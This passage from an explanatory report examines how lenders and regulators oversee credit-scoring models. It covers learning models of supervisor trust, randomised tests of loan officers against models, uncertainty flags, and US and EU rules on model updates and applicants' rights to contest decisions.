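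Lending produces the opposite mistake. Here, acting means making a loan, which is the right choice if the borrower repays. Suppose 88% of applicants would repay and the lender breaks even at an 88% chance of repayment. Of every 1,000 applicants, a worse machine would approve 616 who would repay and 36 who wouldn't, so about 94% of the loans it recommends would be repaid. It would also refuse 264 people who would have repaid, but the supervisor can't see that.

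A supervisor who starts out 55% confident in this machine has about a 75% chance of seeing its first five loans all repaid, which would raise her confidence to 81%. A later default would reduce it to 59%, so she would keep following a machine that is less accurate than she is. She might instead see several early defaults and correctly go back to her own judgement, and either belief about the machine can become permanent.

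With these accuracies, the results depend on p as follows.

| | p up to 33% | p from 33% to 65% | p above 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine is better | She never settles | She learns the truth | She learns the truth |
| Machine is worse | She learns the truth | She learns the truth | She may settle on either answer |

The theory suggests that, because most loan applicants repay, a lender is in greater danger of wrongly trusting a system than of doubting it endlessly. Investigators who check fraud alerts, most of which may be false, are more likely to keep overriding a system that is better than they are.

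De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a machine whose judgement complements the supervisor's. She must decide whether to act only when both favour acting or whenever either does. She learns that she should wait for both if that is the better rule, but she may go on requiring both forever when either would be enough, because she never sees the opportunities she misses. A lender that requires two approvals for every loan could make the same mistake.

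### Why this is not simple distrust

ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where de Véricourt and Gurkan work, stresses that people may keep overriding a better machine because their working conditions prevent them from learning how good it is, and not because of algorithm aversion, the more obvious explanation. The supervisor in the model has no dislike of machines and weighs every verified case correctly, but someone who watched her repeatedly override a better machine could still think she was averse to algorithms.

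Adding distrust to the model doesn't always make things worse. If the overseer gives moderately more weight to her own judgement than she should, the pattern of results stays the same. She might also exaggerate the machine's mistakes. In the lending example, counting each mistake about four times would make her certain to reject the worse machine, but counting each more than about twice could also make her permanently reject a better one.

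The result depends on her ignoring the cases she doesn't verify. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she would learn the truth if she also updated her belief on those cases, or if she saw every outcome. In the lending example, a better machine would refuse about 196 of every 1,000 applicants and a worse one about 348, so she could tell them apart by counting refusals if she knew that 88% of applicants would repay.

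The machine in this theory also never changes, whereas a supervisor's experience with one version of an adaptive model may not apply to the next. The theory shows how an unprejudiced supervisor can fail to learn, but it does not show how often this happens with real loan officers.

### Letting chance settle disagreements

A lender can test its officers against its model by sending a random share of applications to each, as the American car lender in Jansen and colleagues' study did. A lender that compares profit per application doesn't need to know how refused applicants would have repaid, because a refusal earns nothing whether an officer or the model makes it.

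Most of those comparisons are wasted, though, because officers and models usually agree. It is more efficient to have officers decide without seeing the model's recommendation, then toss a coin when the two disagree. Suppose officers review 2,000 applications a month this way and disagree with the model on 200, approving 120 that the model would refuse and refusing 80 that it would approve. The coin toss gives loans to about 60 of the 120 applicants and about 40 of the 80.

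Suppose 9% of the officers' choices default and 14% of the model's do. On average, each of the officers' choices then earns £30 and each of the model's loses £20, so the officers were right to approve the first group and refuse the second. Compared with following the officers every time, the lender misses out on £1,800 a month from the officers' choices it turned down and loses £800 a month on the model's choices it funded.

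The reviews cost far more, at £20 each or £40,000 a month for 2,000, so a lender that already pays for them can add the coin toss for relatively little. The main drawback is how long it takes to collect enough results. Even after a year of lending and another year of waiting for results, the lender would have only about 480 of the loans that the model alone favoured. The margin of error on a 14% default rate would be about three percentage points either way, too wide to rule out the 12% at which these loans break even.

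The coin toss also improves the training data. Each applicant the officer and the model disagreed about had a one-in-two chance of a loan, so developers can count each resulting loan twice. But the lender still learns nothing about applicants both would refuse, unless it also makes some exploration loans.

Vulnerable borrowers need the same protection in the coin toss as in exploration loans. Officers should also be able to stop the coin toss when there is clear evidence of fraud or hardship, but the lender should log those exceptions, because officers could otherwise use them to avoid the test.

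### Blind decisions and feedback

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests asking people for their own decision before showing them the system's, when there is time. This can reveal automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for contrary evidence. If a loan officer would have approved a loan but refuses it after seeing the model's advice, the advice has influenced the decision. Later outcomes can show whether such changes help, at least for the loans the lender makes.

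The EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, also describes having two people judge the same case without knowing each other's decision. Neither is influenced by the other's opinion, but the staff time doubles. A lender could do this for a random sample of cases and compare how often officers disagree with one another with how often they disagree with the model. If officers often disagree about the same files, many of their overrides may reflect only differences in temperament.

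Telling officers how their past overrides turned out is cheaper, but the results come slowly and are incomplete. An officer who approves 20 people a month against the model's advice will have 240 such loans after a year. If 10% of them default, the officer's true default rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 14%, so the lender can't tell whether it is below the 12% break-even rate. The feedback also covers only approvals, so officers hear about every bad loan but never about a good customer they turned away, and they may learn to refuse whenever in doubt.

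In airport security, software adds images of fictional threats to real X-ray scans at unpredictable times, and screeners find out immediately whether they spotted them. A lender could similarly mix in old applications whose outcomes it knows. Loan officers would get instant feedback without putting a borrower at risk, but they couldn't interview the applicants, and the old applications would come only from people the lender had accepted.

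### Sending uncertain cases to people

A lender that can't afford to review every application might review only those about which the model is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. Under selective abstention, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and the officer decides without it. Under selective friction, the officer sees the prediction with a yellow flag. They measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy,

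H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is here the predicted risk of default. Entropy is zero when the model predicts 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 at 50%.

This measure suits a system that decides at 50%, as the paper assumes, but not a lender with a 10% cut-off. If the lender flagged every prediction with an entropy of at least 0.8, it would flag risks between about 24% and 76%. It would miss an applicant at 11%, for whom a small error could have changed the decision, and flag one at 40%, who is well above the cut-off.

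Entropy also doesn't show how much data lies behind a prediction. The self-employed applicants in the earlier example would not be flagged at an estimated risk of 9.5%, even though that estimate came largely from people officers had hand-picked. A lender that wants to find poorly understood cases should flag predictions with wide margins of error and applicants with features that are rare in its records.

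Any measure of uncertainty may flag people from groups with little lending history more often. If the system abstained in these cases, applicants would wait longer and depend more on which officer handled their case, and the officer would lose a prediction that might have helped. With a flag, the officer still sees the prediction, but the flag can also do harm. Sargeant and colleagues are most concerned that officers will refuse applicants whom the system recommended approving because the recommendation was marked uncertain.

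Flags can disadvantage a group even if officers treat them all alike. Suppose the system flags 5% of its recommended approvals in one group and 20% in another, and officers refuse 30% of flagged applicants in both. Of every 1,000 people recommended for approval in each group, officers would refuse 15 in the first and 60 in the second. An adaptive system would also get no repayment data from those 60 people, who belong to the group the lender knows least about, so the next model may flag that group just as often.

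An override in the other direction would help, because when an officer approves a flagged applicant whom the model would refuse, the lender sees how a loan turns out for someone from a group it has seldom lent to. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such overrides will reliably benefit under-represented groups. They cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which most decision-makers' overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged, though a small minority outperformed the algorithm. Angelova and her co-authors studied bail judges, so their findings are only indirect evidence about lending, although *Unequal Uncertainty* presents them as evidence about lenders.

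Sargeant and colleagues prefer flags to abstention mainly on legal grounds, and say that nobody yet knows whether flags improve decisions. A lender that uses flags could require an officer to record a new, checkable fact before refusing someone the model would approve. It should also compare override rates between groups. If it uses abstention instead, it should save the withheld predictions so it can compare the model with officers who decided without seeing its advice.

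### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers misleading. Two concern the technology, namely that systems will stay within the conditions they were designed for and that they will hand unusual cases to a human. The entropy example supports the EDPS's doubts about the second assumption, because a prediction can look certain when the records behind it are unrepresentative.

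Organisations also tend to assume that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, and that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure is a good reason to investigate, but it is not enough to tell whether officers were rubber-stamping. Officers would follow the system nearly every time if they had correctly learned that it was better than they were, or if they had wrongly come to trust it. Having officers decide a sample of cases without seeing the system's recommendations would help to separate these explanations.

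According to the EDPS, people wrongly assume that a system's overseers have the authority and suitable tools to overrule it, understand their task, can carry it out and have the right intentions. Its examples show that these conditions are often missing. Advisers at Polish job centres could formally change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. De Véricourt and Gurkan's supervisor meets all the conditions and can still misjudge the machine forever. So even an organisation that met them all would still have to show its staff enough outcomes to learn from.

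Good intentions may be the hardest of these to ensure. The EDPS also cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests above fairness. If those priorities influence officers' overrides, they will also shape the data used to refit the model.

The EDPS doubts that combining people with machines automatically produces better decisions, and the theory supports this doubt, since a supervisor can settle on the worse of the two. The EDPS also warns against treating oversight as a remedy for a defective system. The self-employed example strengthens this warning, because sound human corrections can introduce a defect at the next refit.

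The last assumption is that explanations improve oversight. The EDPS cites a study of 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations with simple explanations led to worse treatment choices. In Lu's field experiment with loan evaluators, explanations had the opposite effect, so they may mislead mainly people who have nothing to check them against.

The list leaves out the assumption that people will learn from experience whether their interventions help, which is the one de Véricourt and Gurkan's theory most directly contradicts. The EDPS does recommend regular audits, reviews of sampled decisions and feedback to both staff and developers. But reviewing past lending decisions can't show whether officers were right to refuse people unless the lender granted some of those loans anyway.

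## What laws and supervisors require people to control

Some rules require a lender to control how its model changes, while others give applicants rights over individual decisions. Lenders need both kinds of control because each catches mistakes the other misses. If an officer reverses an unfair refusal, the model will still refuse similar applicants. Testing an update well won't help an applicant whose file wrongly contains another person's court judgment.

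### American guidance on bank models

On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies that supervise US banks replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk (SR 11-7 in the Federal Reserve's numbering). The principles in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative (producing text or other content) nor agentic (carrying out tasks with some independence). They therefore cover a model that predicts loan defaults and that developers refit on repayment records.

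The agencies recommend that developers begin with a clear statement of the model's purpose. They also want "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise the model from development through to monitoring. These experts need the knowledge to find a flaw, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get it fixed, even when managers want to launch.

Staff should also compare the model's outputs with what happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. If the two differ by more than the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. However, the guidance does not mention selective labels, so a bank could follow it by testing predictions only on accepted borrowers, which makes the model look better than it is.

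### The end of the annual review

The 2011 guidance called for banks to review every model at least once a year to check that it worked as intended and that earlier validation was still sufficient. The 2026 guidance sets no minimum frequency. How often a bank validates a model now depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, the limits of the data and other practical constraints.

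Linking validation to the pace of change makes sense for adaptive systems, because a lender that refits its model every month could put 12 versions into use between two annual reviews. But a bank that judges each refit separately may find every one too small to validate, which is how bio-creep starts. A fixed review date also ensures that people look at a model that nobody has complained about. Banks that retrain their models would do well to keep an annual review in addition to any checks that a change triggers.

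The agencies state that their model risk management guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) more cautiously states that banks will not face criticism for non-compliance "alone". Examiners can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

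The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It generally excludes smaller banks, unless they rely heavily on models or use complex ones. It does not directly cover online lenders that are not banks. A bank that buys a model from another company should still validate it, even if the seller keeps the code and data secret.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring. In the same bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies would soon ask for public comments on model risk, and on banks' use of AI in particular.

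They do not appear to have issued the request by early December. In June, a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described it as planned. A mid-November article by the law firm Steptoe, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), mentions the April guidance and a September framework from state supervisors but not the request. The FDIC did ask for comments on its information technology examinations, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but that is a separate consultation.

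### When an AI agent manages the model

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the April guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly. On 4 November the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess these systems. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) takes its title from the US government's new name for AI.

The OCC (2026) suggests that banks could apply stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. For example, a basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

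This could affect how banks supervise retraining. If developers refit a model that predicts loan defaults and a committee approves it, the April guidance applies. If an AI agent instead chooses the training data, compares the candidate replacements and puts the best one into use, examiners would probably assess the agent under the November framework, even though the model it retrains is an ordinary one.

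Steptoe explains that, under the framework, a single validation may not be enough for systems that change through updates, new prompts or a supplier's modifications. A default model that a lender refits every month also changes through updates, so the same concern applies to it. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

### European rules on systems that keep learning

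The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. This category excludes fraud detection and the scoring of companies. If a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes into service, Article 15(4) requires its developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. The Act calls this influence a feedback loop.

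Lawyers could disagree about whether this rule covers a model that staff refit once a year. A lender might argue that it does not, because each version stays fixed while in use.

The problem would remain even under that argument, because Article 10 applies to the training data of any high-risk system that learns from data. The company that develops the system, called the provider, must examine the data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. It must also identify data gaps that would prevent it from complying with the Act. The unknown outcomes of refused applicants could be one of these gaps.

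Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must assess whether it meets the EU AI Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider planned them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a lender could plan to refit its model regularly with the same target and features, and set limits on how much the results may change.

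Providers of credit-scoring systems carry out this assessment themselves, so a bank that builds its own model would write the plan and decide whether it was good enough. The authorities could check its work later.

None of these duties applies yet. EU legislators have postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, and a routine refit might not count.

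Banking law already restricts some updates. EU banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need must get permission for material changes and notify their supervisor of others. A model that changed itself every night would be hard to fit into this process. The European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination also expect banks to understand their automated credit models, test the results regularly, and have procedures for overrides and escalation. European supervisors have not banned self-updating credit models outright, but the banks in the ECB's workshops avoid them.

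### Approving updates in advance

Under a US law passed in December 2022, a medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with its device. The plan describes future changes to the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans from two makes of scanner. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain the program for a third make, as long as the new version detects at least as many strokes as the old one in a set of test scans. The manufacturer could not use this plan to retrain the program to look for tumours, because that would change what the device is for.

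The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The last column shows how a lender might adapt them.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer provides | A lender's version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | One refit a year, with the same features and the same definition of a bad loan |
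| Modification protocol | How it will manage data, retrain, test and release each version | Test on the newest three months of labelled loans, and reject any version whose predicted default rate is over 1.5 points out in any risk band |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | Estimate who would newly be refused, including after several refits in a row |

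The FDA also limits how manufacturers can use these updates to justify new products. A manufacturer can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer has to compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. This makes it harder for small declines to accumulate from one product to the next.

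A bank supervisor could ask for similar plans, but testing would be harder. A manufacturer can test its program on scans from patients whose diagnoses are known, but a lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. The supervisor could require the plan to include a small number of exploration loans. The supervisor would also have to allow for emergencies, since a plan written in 2019 would not have covered payment holidays during a pandemic.

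### The right to challenge an automated decision

Approving a model's updates does not help an applicant who believes the lender made a mistake. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

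A lender may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let applicants obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether these rules also apply to a company that supplies a score. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, to explain the data it held on her and delete some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it worked, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only provided information and its customers made the decisions.

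The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. A lender therefore cannot count on avoiding Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever decision the score implies.

The court did not set a rate of agreement with the algorithm that would show strong reliance on it. As with the Spanish police officers who used VioGén, a high rate would not by itself prove rubber-stamping. A sample of decisions that people make without seeing the algorithm's output would be better evidence.

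In February 2025, the court ruled in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court said she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be.

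A lender whose model learns from its own results can give this explanation only if it keeps the version used for the decision. If the lender refused someone in January and refitted the model in February, running the application again in March would not explain the refusal, because it would show only what the new version predicts.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. If adopted, the change would make clear that a lender can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

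### The new consumer credit rules

The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive gives borrowers a broader right to human intervention. Article 48 required member states to adopt the necessary national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

Under Article 18, consumers can ask for human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. They are entitled to a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision, though the lender does not have to change either.

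The directive closes a gap in the GDPR. The GDPR's Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, so a lender might add a reviewer just to avoid it, and applicants would lose the right to contest the result. Under the directive, applicants keep that right even if an officer made the decision with the model's help. If a customer asks for a review, the directive requires an employee who can do more than explain the decision.

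### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the design of a high-risk system rather than an applicant's rights. Providers must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Several of the mistaken assumptions that the EDPS identifies concern these conditions.

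For credit scoring, these duties also start on 2 December 2027. They do not require a person to review every loan. A lender could assign people to monitor results across thousands of decisions and intervene when something goes wrong, provided those people have the means to do it properly.

In the United States, the OCC's November framework makes a similar distinction between a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, and a human on the loop, who monitors an independently acting system and can intervene. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change what the system does. Clicking a button to approve each result may not amount to meaningful oversight.

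In the framework's examples, the risk level depends heavily on human involvement. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions fall in the highest of four tiers, while AI-assisted underwriting falls in the second. A bank could therefore have an incentive to describe a system as assisting its underwriters even when they rarely disagree with it, so examiners would need to look at what the underwriters actually do.

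### Reasons without a right to review

US law entitles people who are refused credit to reasons, but gives them no general right to have a person reconsider the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific main reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

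A specific reason, such as too many recent applications for credit, can help an applicant spot a mistake or improve their chances next time. If the mistake is in a credit report, US law lets the applicant dispute it with the credit bureau. But an applicant with accurate records and an unusual explanation has no right to have a loan officer consider that explanation.

According to Legal 500, the OCC's risk tiers also depend partly on whether a bank can trace an AI system's output to reasons good enough for these notices. In an adaptive system, those reasons may change with each refit, so the lender has to generate them from the version that assessed the applicant. The table compares the rules as of December 2026.

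| | In force for credit decisions? | Covers decisions made with human involvement? | Can the applicant request a human review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes | Only if the person's role is nominal, or a score largely decides the case | Yes, if the decision relies on a contract or consent |
| Consumer credit directive | Yes, since 20 November 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act Article 14 | From 2 December 2027 | Yes | No |
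| US adverse-action notices | Yes | Yes | No |

### Why somebody should have to answer

The lending experiments did not show that human review reliably improves decisions, but much of the argument for these rights does not depend on accuracy. Someone who is refused a loan may lose the chance to buy a car or keep a business open. Supporters argue that the lender therefore owes that person an explanation and a fair hearing, just as a court should hear an appeal even if most appeals fail.

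Software also cannot take responsibility for a decision, so if everyone at the lender can blame the model, they have little reason to fix it. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that people should be able to contest significant decisions made by AI, and discusses how the law could make that right work.

A right to contest would also be fairly cheap. If 3% of the example lender's 4,000 refused applicants request a review each month, at £20 per review, the 120 reviews cost £2,400. If officers approve 30 of these applicants, whose average default risk is 15%, the lender loses another £900 on those loans. The total is £3,300, or 55p for each of the 6,000 loans the model approves. Reviewing all 10,000 applications would cost £200,000.

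The fairness argument therefore supports review on request better than review of every case. Applicants also know when they have information the lender lacks. But confident, well-informed people are more likely to complain, so the lender should tell every refused applicant how to ask for a review and make the process simple.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

A person can be formally responsible without having much control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the company and its technology. A loan officer who has two minutes per file and whose manager discourages overrides could easily end up in this position.

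In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found that people often cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore give governments false confidence in flawed algorithms. He would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both for public review.

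Johannes Walter reached a similar conclusion about the AI Act in *Human Oversight Done Right*, a 2023 policy brief for the German research institute ZEW. He argued that the Act should have people monitor AI only when this is effective.

These are strong objections to allowing a harmful system on the grounds that a person will oversee it, but weaker objections to letting an applicant contest a refusal. The applicant may benefit from being heard even if the officer cannot judge the model as a whole. But the officer should be able to change the decision and report a pattern of mistakes to the people who run the model. Otherwise the lender may keep making the same error and correct it only for applicants who complain.

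Executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have also suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than individual review, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026).

Since 2016, British banks have had to name senior managers who are responsible for particular areas of the business. Regulators can penalise a senior manager if the bank breaks a rule in their area and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A chief risk officer can change a model's cut-off or stop an update, so it is more reasonable to hold that person responsible for the model than an officer who sees one file at a time.

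Reuters reported in October that US supervisors were asking banks whether people remained involved in key decisions and how the banks could shut down autonomous systems (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The questions were more about advanced AI agents than ordinary credit scores.

### Rules that reach the target

Most of these rules leave the choice of target to the lender. SR 26-2 recommends that banks state a model's purpose clearly and compare its results with its objectives, but does not specify those objectives. The OCC's framework takes a similar approach. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, and treat anything outside that purpose as a control failure even if the result seems reasonable. This could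 stop a bank from using a marketing model to approve loans, but a purpose such as "assess credit risk" would fit many targets.

A binding US regulation comes closer by requiring lenders that include an applicant's age in a credit score to use a statistically sound system, revalidate it periodically and adjust it when necessary to keep it predictive. But under the regulation, the system is meant to serve the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts, according to the lender's business judgement.

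The AI Act will require more openness about the choice of target. Under Annex IV, the provider of a high-risk system must explain the system's main design choices in its technical documentation, including "what the system is designed to optimise for". The provider must give its reasons and assumptions but need not show that it compared several targets. Authorities will be able to ask for this documentation, but applicants will have no general right to see it.

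EU banking law defines the outcome that one type of model must predict. When a bank uses its own estimates of default to calculate its capital, it must count a borrower as in default once the borrower is more than 90 days overdue on a material debt, or earlier if the borrower seems unlikely to pay in full. For consumer loans, arrears of €100 or less are not material. The bank must predict default over one year, and the resulting ratings must play an essential role in how it approves credit. It can still use a different target in a separate model for screening applicants.

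The consumer credit directive limits the lender's objective more directly. Lenders must assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. They may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as the agreement requires. A lender therefore cannot approve a loan just because it expects to profit from late charges or repeated refinancing, even if a model trained on long-run profit recommends the loan. EU discrimination law can also rule out an objective that puts women or an ethnic minority at a disadvantage without adequate justification.

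Within those limits, a lender could still change its screening model's definition of a bad loan from 90 days overdue to 60, and then refuse people like Ana, who pay late but in full. Under the directive, Ana could ask an officer to reconsider her application, but she would have no right to make the lender reconsider the 60-day rule.
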